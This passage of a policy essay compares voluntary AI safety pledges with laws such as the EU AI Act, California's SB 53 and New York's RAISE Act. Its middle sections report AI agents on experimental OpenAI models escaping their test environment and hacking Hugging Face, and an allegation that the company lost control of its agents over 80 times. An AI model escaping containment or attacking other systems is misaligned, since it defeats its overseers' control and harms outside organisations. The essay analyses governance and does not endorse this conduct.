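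That text is very short, and the code of practice supplies the detail. A company that signs the code's safety and security chapter writes a framework with its own criteria for acceptable risk. It must consider at least four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattack and harmful manipulation. It may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. This is close to the stopping rule from Seoul that the White House Accord left out. The company still chooses the criteria, but it must send the AI Office a report explaining its decision, and officials can disagree.

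Officials can also demand documents and test the model themselves. The Commission can order a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum for companies with a turnover above €500 million, which includes the big developers.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could enforce them with fines only from 2 August 2026, so by early December it had held that power for four months. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The delays the Commission proposed in November 2025 covered "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring, not these duties.

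### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), it covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. Most duties fall on "large frontier developers", those that, together with affiliated companies, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

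The law deals only with catastrophic risk, which it defines as the risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's control.

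A large developer must:

- publish a safety framework, review it every year and follow it;
- publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results when it releases a new model, and disclose how far outside evaluators took part;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of risks from models it uses internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses;
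- report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger;
- make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its compliance with the framework.

The law also protects employees who report dangers or violations, but mainly those whose job is to assess or manage these risks. A large developer must give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns and tell them each month what it has done in response.

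Developers with lower revenue have some of the same duties, such as reporting incidents and publishing basic information about each new model. But the civil penalties apply only to large developers, so a well-funded start-up could train a huge model and fail to report an incident without risking a fine under SB 53.

### How a company's own policy becomes enforceable

SB 53 requires a large developer to write down its approach to ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards and the security of model weights, and makes it liable for not following what it wrote. The law doesn't set a minimum standard of safety.

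Suppose a company's framework promises that outside biologists will test every new model for two weeks before release, but the company releases one after giving them only three days with it. If the framework were only a pledge, critics could complain. Under California's SB 53, the Attorney General can sue the company for failing to comply with its own framework, and a court can impose a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, even if nobody was harmed. Only the Attorney General can seek the penalty.

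A company can avoid violations by promising less in its framework. A promise only to consider pausing, like the one in Anthropic's voluntary policy, is nearly impossible to break. The framework must describe the company's approach to using outside assessors, but that approach could be to hardly use them.

A company can also change its framework, and it has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and a justification. The company in the example might therefore cut its testing from two weeks to three days, release the model and tell the public several weeks later. This is still better than a pledge, under which the company might never explain the change.

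The policy that SB 53 makes enforceable may not be a company's best-known one. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to comply with the law, and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Breaking a promise in the voluntary policy breaks the law only if the compliance framework contains the same promise or if Anthropic misleads people about what it has done.

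SB 53 does not specify how to count violations. If a company skips a required test and keeps the model on sale for 30 days, it may have committed one violation or 30, so the maximum penalty could be $1 million or $30 million. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties under older consumer laws, at $1,250 per violation. The total was so large because the company had made so many misleading communications. A court might not count violations the same way under SB 53. The penalty must also depend on how severe the violation is, but the law gives no scale.

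It can also be hard to tell whether a company has broken its framework. In February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming. Nolan (2026) reported that this might become the first test of the law. OpenAI had rated the model as a high cybersecurity risk, and the watchdog argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required extra safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI read the framework as requiring them only when a model could also work by itself for long periods, and said it was confident that it had complied. If that reading is reasonable, a court may be reluctant to punish OpenAI for following it, even though OpenAI wrote the ambiguous sentence.

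### New York, Illinois and Asia

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act started out tougher than California's law and ended up quite similar. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. The amendments removed a ban on releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. They also cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, so that a first violation can cost a company $1 million instead of $10 million, and a later one $3 million instead of $30 million, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains.

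From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing severe risks, as California does. They will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The act also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that this office can write rules, so New York can fill gaps in the law without passing another one.

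| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who has the main duties** | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Developers with a model above 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | The same thresholds as California |
| **Main duties** | Evaluate models, reduce risks, report incidents, secure the model | Publish and follow a framework, report on each model, report incidents | Much like California's, with faster incident reports and disclosures to a state office |
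| **Who enforces it** | European Commission, through the AI Office | Attorney General | Attorney General and the Department of Financial Services |
| **Maximum penalty** | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| **Applies from** | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

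Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law that goes further than either state's in checking compliance. It is the first in the United States to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The law takes effect in January 2027, but its requirements on frameworks and audits don't begin until January 2028.

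South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires developers of the largest models, those trained with at least 10^26 operations, to identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. China has no single AI law, but rules from 2023 require a public chatbot service that could influence public opinion to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. This gives Chinese officials more control over a launch than any American regulator has, but the rules deal mainly with what the chatbot tells people and much less with severe risks.

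### What happened when OpenAI's models hacked another company

In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days, according to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, and OpenAI claims that it learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later. Although a law on frontier AI should be expected to cover an incident like this, the state said that the hack didn't meet SB 53's threshold for a report, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

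The law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Losing control of a model counts only if it kills or injures someone. Other harm counts only if it comes from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines with very high thresholds. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can count without causing harm, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The California Legislature's analysis of the bill shows that late amendments narrowed some kinds of incident to those that cause harm. The same round of amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

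In August, OpenAI asked California to close part of this gap. It wants the law to require developers to monitor models still in training or testing for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) points out that OpenAI had opposed the law and was the first major developer to ask for changes to it. The request came after the hack, but it still goes beyond what the company had to do.

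Meanwhile, Attorney General Rob Bonta had opened a formal investigation, and in late September he subpoenaed OpenAI (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November he sued. The complaint's caption cites the state's unfair competition law and a public nuisance statute, both much older than SB 53. Bonta wants civil penalties and a court order to stop the dangerous conduct, whereas SB 53 provides only for penalties.

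California's suit against OpenAI alleges that the company told the public it tested models under strict control but failed to follow its own internal policies. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas mostly with blog posts, other public information and heavily limited records. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports the response of OpenAI's spokesperson, who said that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has identified, and that the company has worked constructively with Attorney General Bonta's office.

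A court has yet to rule on these allegations. If Bonta wins on the claim about misleading the public, a company's safety assurances could cost it money even where no AI law requires them, because ordinary consumer protection law would give a pledge some legal force. Companies might then take more care to keep their promises, or make fewer of them.

### How law and pledges compare

Law's clearest advantage is that it covers companies that refuse to promise anything. Meta declined to sign the EU code and DeepSeek signed neither of the main early pledges, but both have to follow the AI Act if they offer a large enough model in Europe.

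However, the amount of computation used to train a model is a poor measure of its danger. The usual estimate of the operations needed is six times the model's active parameters times the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in its training data. DeepSeek's V3 model, from December 2024, had 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. That is about a third of the EU's threshold and 3% of California's, yet the model competed with the best of its time. The EU could still designate such a model individually. California would need to change its definition, and from January 2027 a state department must recommend each year whether to do so.

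Laws are more precise than pledges, but mostly about procedure. SB 53 sets exact deadlines for reports and a numerical threshold for which companies it covers. Like the Seoul commitments, it leaves companies almost entirely free to decide how dangerous a model must be before they hold it back. A company that released a model it knew to be extremely dangerous would not violate SB 53 by that alone, provided its framework allowed the release and it told the truth about the risk. EU law is stricter because it requires companies to reduce systemic risks, whatever their own policies contain.

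SB 53 is weakest on verification. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to check compliance, so the state must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Incident reports are also exempt from public records requests, and the public will see only anonymised annual summaries. Still, the ban on false statements is an improvement, because outsiders who grade companies on their official reports can trust those reports more if lying in one can lead to a lawsuit.

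The Illinois audits should help from 2028, but like the chemical industry's audits, they could pass a company whose own standards are weak. The EU's AI Office can go beyond a company's framework and test the model itself, which probably makes the EU's system the strongest of these on paper. How well it works in practice depends partly on whether the office has enough skilled people to use its powers.

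Pledges are much faster to write than laws. About two months after the Hugging Face attack, the Accord's signatories agreed not to let their models hack other systems. SB 53 still had a gap on this point in early December. New York's law will take effect more than a year after the legislature first passed it. Some legal instruments, such as the EU's code and the rules that New York's new office can issue, can be written faster than a statute, but even these need consultation.

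The main advantage of law over a pledge is that a company can't drop it when its strategy changes. Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause in a single revision of its policy, which it could not have done if the pause had been a statutory duty. A law also stays in force after the government that passed it leaves office, unless it is repealed, whereas the 2023 White House commitments lost most of their political weight when the Biden administration ended.

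But a law isn't permanent either. New York weakened the RAISE Act before it took effect, and SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law overrides it. Courts can also strike laws down. Elon Musk's AI company is challenging a different California law, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, on the grounds that this violates its right to free speech. In March 2026 a judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues because the company had not shown that it was likely to win, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a broad ruling on appeal could undo disclosure laws across the country. SB 53 would be an obvious target because it consists largely of disclosure requirements.

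### A new model without its safety report

Suppose a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue has signed both the Seoul commitments and the EU code. In its framework under SB 53, it promises to publish a safety report with every release. On 1 February 2027, it makes a new model, trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, available to anyone in California or Europe. It calls the release "experimental" and publishes the report 42 days later.

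Under the Seoul commitments, the company may not have broken its word. The signatories promised to assess risks before release and to be open about how they carry out their promises, but the text sets no deadline for a report on each model. The company can say that it did the tests and was still writing them up. Journalists and legislators may criticise it, as they criticised Google over Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the pledge itself brings no further consequences.

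Under SB 53, the company violates the law on the day of release, because a large developer must publish its summary before or when it releases a new model. The "experimental" label probably won't help. The law exempts a release whose main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model, which would cover a trial with a few invited testers but hardly a product that anyone can use. The claim that this is "not a frontier model" fails too, because the law defines that term by a numerical threshold for training compute.

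The Attorney General can then sue, but doesn't have to. If the court counts one violation, the maximum penalty is $1 million, which this company earns in less than an hour. If it counts each day separately, the maximum is $42 million. The company also broke its own framework, which might count as a further violation. SB 53 doesn't give the state power to take the model off the market. New York could also seek a penalty, since its law will apply by then.

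In Europe the report goes to the AI Office, and the public may see only a summary or nothing at all. A company could therefore publish nothing and still comply fully. But if this company hasn't sent the office anything either, it has missed the code's deadline. The code expects the report by the time of release and allows up to 15 more business days if the company is acting in good faith and sends an interim version, so 42 days is too long in either case.

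A company that misses that deadline breaks the code, but it breaks the Act only if it has also failed in a legal duty, such as assessing the risks. The office can check by demanding the documents. If the company didn't assess the risks properly, the Commission can fine it up to $300 million (3% of $10 billion) and order it to restrict or withdraw the model.

| | Seoul commitments | SB 53 | EU AI Act and code |
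|---|---|---|---|
| **Is the late report a breach?** | Arguable | Yes, from the first day | Of the code, yes; of the Act, only if the company also failed in a legal duty |
| **Who should get the report?** | The public, with exceptions | The public, with redactions | The AI Office; the public gets a summary at most |
| **Who can act?** | Critics | Attorney General | European Commission |
| **Heaviest consequence** | Bad publicity | $1 million, or more if each day counts | $300 million and withdrawal of the model |

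California's system is the most open, which makes it more useful than the EU's to a researcher who wants to read about a model, but its fine is small. The EU regulator can work largely out of public view, but it has the strongest powers and is better placed to get a dangerous model off the market.

### The case against law

Critics often say that AI changes faster than legislators can write laws. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, explains that acting early can lock in bad rules, while waiting can leave people exposed. It suggests that a law can first make companies produce evidence, which legislators then use to write better rules. That is a good argument for reporting duties, but it works only if the reports cover what goes wrong. Legislators wrote SB 53 with loss of control in mind, yet the reports it required in its first year didn't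 cover the most famous example, the Hugging Face attack, which the public learned about because OpenAI disclosed it.

Critics can also fairly object that the American laws are mostly about paperwork. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around requiring developers to publish and carry out safety frameworks, which is roughly what the leading companies had already promised to do. Such a law may change little for Anthropic or OpenAI. It helps more with companies that publish less or might be tempted to stop, because they can no longer abandon a burdensome promise without consequences.

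The size of the fines is a weak point. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for even the smallest company that counts as large under SB 53, far too little to deter a company in the race model described earlier. The maximum European fine is much larger, but it is still only 11 days' revenue for the company in the example, and a company might accept that to get ahead of a rival. The power to withdraw a model is a better deterrent because it takes away what the company hoped to gain. Lawsuits burden companies in other ways too. OpenAI now has to defend its testing in court and may have to hand over internal documents, which it would probably pay far more than $1 million to avoid.

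The concern that regulation will burden small firms applies less to SB 53 and the RAISE Act than to most laws. Training one model with 10^26 operations probably costs tens of millions of dollars in computing, and a company that does so is still exempt from most of both laws if its revenue is below $500 million. The EU has a lower computing threshold and no exemption for low revenue, so a smaller European developer has more reason to object.

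Following several laws at once also adds work. Levi and colleagues describe a patchwork of state laws, whereas the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine argues in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that the three states' rules are similar enough to form a national standard in practice. The second view seems more accurate for the main duties. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, notes that Illinois uses the same thresholds for computing power and revenue as California's template, so a company can largely write one framework for all three states. The differences in incident deadlines and audits are a minor nuisance for a company of this size.

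The hardest objection to answer is that laws are difficult to enforce across national borders. California can't easily collect a penalty from a developer in Hangzhou, and once a company has published a model's weights, no regulator can recall every copy. The EU can require companies to follow its rules to sell in its market, which puts strong pressure on those that want European customers but almost none on the rest. A company in any country can sign a pledge, but signing doesn't ensure that it will comply. Zhipu signed one in Seoul and still hasn't published the framework it promised.

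## How pledges become law, and how they delay it

Supporters of company pledges emphasize that legislators can use them as a first draft of a law, while critics emphasize that pledges can give legislators a reason to put off legislating. Events since 2023 offer some evidence for both views.

### From a company's policy to a statute

Anthropic hoped from the start that rivals would write policies similar to its Responsible Scaling Policy, that these might become an industry standard, and that legislators might then borrow from them. Much of that happened within about two years. Rivals copied the format, the Seoul pledge made it common, and during 2025 the EU's code, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all called for such frameworks.

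The laws share so much of the frameworks' structure that it is hard to doubt legislators borrowed some of it. However, Anthropic is not a neutral source on this, and legislators might have required written safety plans anyway, as regulators of other dangerous industries do.

| Part of a company's framework | EU code | SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| **Written policy on severe risks** | Yes, for the AI Office; the public may see only a summary | Yes, for the public |
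| **Thresholds that the company chooses** | Yes, as its criteria for acceptable risk | Yes |
| **Security of model weights** | Yes | The company describes its approach |
| **Outside checks** | The AI Office can also test the model itself | The company describes how it uses outside assessors, if it does |
| **Promise to stop if the risk is too high** | Yes, by the company's own criteria | No |

The American laws include the parts of companies' pledges that are easiest to check but omit the commitment to pause. New York's original ban on releasing unreasonably risky models came close to such a commitment, but it was dropped after the governor complained about vague duties. Companies' pause commitments are just as vague. A company can accept that vagueness in its own policy, but in a law it would make a breach hard for a prosecutor to prove.

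According to *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026), safety advocates also concentrated on modest measures, such as transparency laws, because these "felt like all that was possible" while AI still looked like an ordinary technology. Amodei now considers those measures insufficient.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill before the US House of Representatives, would also make large developers publish a framework and comply with it. Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the bill in July with Democrat Lori Trahan. As in California, a company would have 30 days to justify a material change to its framework. But a federal official would set minimum requirements for frameworks, so a company could no longer satisfy the law by promising almost nothing. Every large developer would also need a yearly audit from a firm in which it has no financial interest.

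A licensed organisation would also judge whether the biggest developers' frameworks and safeguards are adequate. It could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out not to be safe enough, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. This is a much better incentive than the Accord gives its auditors. The bill also counts any loss of control of a frontier model as a reportable incident, even if nobody is hurt, so it would probably have covered the attack on Hugging Face.

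Its weak point is that it defines safeguards as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A developer that expects its model to cure major diseases could use this definition to justify a great deal of danger.

### Promises in court

A pledge can also gain legal force without a new statute if courts accept arguments like California's claim that OpenAI misled the public about its testing. Claims about what a company already does are the easiest to challenge, since the state can compare them with internal records. A promise about the future, such as Anthropic's old promise to pause, would be harder to challenge because the company may have meant it and later changed its mind.

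Such cases seem more likely to come from states than from the federal government. Duball noticed that when President Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he left out the Federal Trade Commission, the agency that polices deceptive business claims.

Private plaintiffs can sue too. Duball describes a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, in which the plaintiffs rely on a California computer-fraud law and argue that the agents' autonomy does not excuse the company. That claim doesn't depend on a pledge, but pledges could matter in a negligence case, where a court asks what a reasonable developer would have done. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that voluntary frameworks with broad participation tend to "harden into de facto standards of care". A plaintiff could then use a pledge against a company that never signed it, by showing that all the company's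 competitors took a precaution it skipped.

### The Accord and the bill that failed the same day

The clearest American test of whether a pledge delays law came on 29 September 2026, the day of the White House Accord. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if any senator objects (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, objected.

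Under the bill, as described in Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department would set enforceable standards. Developers would have to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release and report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was in immediate danger. The bill would have made something like the administration's voluntary review mandatory.

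The record doesn't support the conclusion that the Accord killed the bill. According to Roll Call, Cruz objected that the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and said that a federal standard must also deal with the patchwork of state laws. He wanted a role for "independent judges" and warned against legislating hastily. None of these reasons involved the Accord, and the White House released the Accord's text only later that day.

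Congress had also stalled well before the lunch. In mid-September the Senate blocked a Republican's bill for an AI "kill switch" (The Express Tribune, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). A draft from Senate negotiators would have given AI firms a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). By the morning of 29 September, hours before the Accord, Cruz and his Democratic negotiating partner, Amy Klobuchar, were saying that their talks were at a standstill and that the committee would not act before the election (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

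The Accord gave opponents of legislation something to talk about. After the White House lunch, House Speaker Mike Johnson promised "steady hands" rather than a bill and praised the industry's statement of principles. When a reporter asked Trump why the public should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, he answered, "Because they're outstanding people."

Yet the Accord itself says that "it may make sense to codify these steps" eventually. Thom Tillis, a Republican senator, described a similar sequence, in which companies would work out what rules they could operate under and some form of certification might follow. Brian Schatz, a Democrat who co-sponsored Warner's bill, doubted that companies approaching "the biggest IPOs in human history" would restrain themselves if it hurt their share price.

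### Attempts to override state laws

A federal pledge would matter much more if states could no longer pass their own AI laws. Federal law can override, or preempt, state law, and the Trump administration has sought this for AI. In December 2025 the president ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a single national standard, according to Ropes & Gray. The White House argued that "a patchwork of conflicting state laws" would hold back American innovation, Maui Now reported.

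The order also threatens states with the loss of federal money. Senator Brian Schatz's office announced the GUARDRAILS Act, a bill to repeal the order. Its sponsors argue that states should not suffer for protecting people while Congress delays. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself. SB 53 took effect three weeks after Trump signed the order, and New York and Illinois later completed their own laws.

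Congress could override state AI laws, and several of the bills with serious safety rules would do so. The Senate negotiators' draft included an override. According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, the FRONTIER Act would override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois but leave other state laws, such as those on child safety, in place. Republican support may depend on an override. Accepting one would be worthwhile to get a strong federal law, but a weak federal law that overrides state laws would leave the public with less protection than it has now.

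### The proposals in circulation

| Proposal | Who is behind it | What it would do | Progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **FRONTIER Act** | Obernolte and Trahan | Require frameworks and audits, with licensed assessors for the biggest developers | Introduced in July |
| **AI Risk Management and Security Act** | Warner and Schatz | Create a safety board with access to models before release | Cruz objected in September |
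| **Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act** | Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar | Outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced development | Introduced in September |
| **Anthropic's draft bill** | Anthropic | Require outside evaluators; let courts block a model | Leaked in October; Anthropic promised changes |
| **Amodei's outline** | Anthropic's chief executive | Require licensed testing and limit the speed of development | An essay, with no bill text |

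The Sanders-Casar ban goes furthest. Reason, a libertarian magazine, reports in *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that it also covers systems with listed "precursor" traits and would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The magazine objects that the ban would criminalize current AI. If the traits are broad enough to identify a dangerous system early, they may also cover products that people already use. Casar has since called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) found in September that senators expected neither the Sanders-Casar ban nor its main rivals to advance.

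Anthropic has put forward two quite different sets of ideas. One is a draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block the model, and the court would not have to defer to the department or to outside evaluators.

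Hashim collects the main criticisms of the draft. Evaluators could certify themselves, so Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects them to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits". The court would have to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to its developer and users but, as Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out, the draft doesn't tell it to consider the harm of leaving the model on the market. The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. A month later California asked a court for an order against OpenAI, which is the sort of case such a clause might complicate. Hashim says the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security and on models that escape containment.

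The draft is hard to reconcile with what Anthropic had said in June. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the company said that any override of state law should be "surgical", and The Decoder reports that Anthropic proposed a system for rating and assigning evaluators, to stop developers from shopping for a lenient one. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied to critics that the leaked text did not include everything the company wanted and that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answers that anyone who sends legislators a bill is telling them what they would accept.

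Six weeks after the leak, Amodei's outline took nearly the opposite position on the disputed points. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) lists its proposals. Developers would assess risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models, and the government could block releases and training through a defined administrative process. Developers would have to admit embedded evaluators. The law would also prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement and moderate the pace of progress across the industry.

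Amodei presents Anthropic's recent voluntary measures as first steps towards these rules, which the company hopes to formalise. Anthropic is trying out a practice to get it into law, as it did with safety frameworks. The leaked draft is a reason to wait for the bill text before giving the company much credit.

### Is it regulatory capture?

Regulatory capture is when an industry bends regulation to serve itself. David Sacks, a White House adviser, made this charge against Amodei's plan, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). The usual worry is that costly rules protect big companies from small competitors.

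The FRONTIER Act limits that danger by applying its heaviest duties only to developers that, over three years, have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. No start-up is close to those thresholds. The objection is stronger against Amodei's wish to moderate the pace of the whole industry, because limiting the pace makes it harder for anyone to overtake the leaders, including Anthropic.

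Amodei argues that pledges can't protect the public because, even if most companies behave well, "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger it. This is a reason for rules that bind every company, but it doesn't show that Anthropic's version of them is fair. Still, he would let the government block his own company's training runs, which someone seeking only an advantage would be unlikely to request. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for strict limits on the same day, although *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) had earlier described a chilly reception for his proposals outside Anthropic.

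The leaked draft is better evidence of capture than the outline, but for the opposite of Sacks's reason. The draft's critics feared its rules would be too weak to restrain Anthropic. Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, thinks the company worries more about the government enforcing rules against Anthropic than about whether the government can enforce them against everyone. That worry is understandable, since the government had forced one of Anthropic's models off the market in June, but it is a poor basis for a safety law.

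### What the November elections changed

Democrats won both houses of Congress and take control in January 2027. The majority party chairs the committees, so Cruz will lose the committee chairmanship from which he has led the Senate's negotiations. A spokesperson for Chuck Schumer, the Democrats' Senate leader, has said that AI will be "a top priority". Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, told Stanton that voters had shown they were unhappy about AI and that some Republicans may now cooperate. According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), AI decided few races, but strong legislation has become much more likely.

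Trump can still veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that he expects vetoes and thinks a bipartisan override is possible but unlikely. The elections therefore raised the chance that Congress will pass a bill more than the chance that one will become law.

A growing threat of legislation should lead companies to make firmer pledges, and some did in the weeks after the vote. OpenAI let in outside assessors, Anthropic delayed a training run, and the Accord's signatories accepted deadlines, the first of which falls days before the new Congress meets. But the summer's hacking incidents were also pushing companies in this direction, and Anthropic had promised to admit evaluators in September, so the timing is only weak evidence that the threat of legislation caused the firmer pledges.

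### When a pledge leads to law and when it delays it

The case that pledges feed into law is stronger than the case that they delay it, because the laws exist and anyone can compare them with the frameworks. Showing that a pledge caused a delay would require a legislature that was close to acting and held back because of the pledge. Congress was not close to acting in September. California, New York and Illinois are a better test, since their legislators passed laws even though they knew that the leading companies had already published frameworks.

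Pledges may weaken laws more than they delay them. Legislators who start from what companies already do can act quickly and answer the complaint that their rules are unworkable, but they tend not to require much more. Neither of the American laws in the table above ended up requiring companies to hold back a dangerous model, which is the promise companies have found hardest to keep.

Pledges are most likely to delay law when the people in charge already oppose legislation and want something to offer in its place, as in Washington in September 2026. The damage there was limited because the states could still act, so overriding state laws with only a pledge to replace them would do the most harm. Legislators can copy a pledge into law only if a majority wants a law and the pledge is public and specific enough to enforce. They couldn't copy the administration's framework for reviewing models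 before release, because it was still secret in October when Democrats pressed the White House about it, according to *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026).

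## What philanthropic money can and cannot do

Donors don't have to wait for Congress, and they are giving more to AI safety than ever before. A system of safety rules needs five things: knowledge about the risks, written standards, checks on whether companies meet them, a way to cover the cost of restraint, and a way to compel companies that refuse to take part. Grants can help with some of these much more than others.

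| Job | Can a grant do it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Produce knowledge | Yes | Researchers can study the risks and publish what they find, though some work needs access that only a company can give |
| Write standards | It can pay for a draft | A government, an insurer or the companies must adopt the draft before it changes anything |
| Check conduct | In part | A grant pays the checkers, but the company decides whether to let them in |
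| Meet the cost of restraint | Only on a tiny scale | One long delay can cost a company more than donors give in a year |
| Compel the unwilling | No | A donor can pay for a campaign or a lawsuit, but only a public authority can give an order |

The history of electricity illustrates the second job. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Wojciech Zaremba credits electricity's safety partly to Underwriters Laboratories, an independent testing body, and to the National Electrical Code, an industry standard. Private groups wrote the code, but builders have to follow it because states and cities made it law. A donor could pay for an equivalent code for AI, but a legislature would still have to make it binding.

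### Who gives, and for what

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is by far the largest funder. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, through their foundation, Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical safety research, security and building up the field. The funder is on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and in August alone it committed about as much as in all of 2025.

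Its largest AI safety grant, of $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research. It has also become much faster at approving grants. It took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety.

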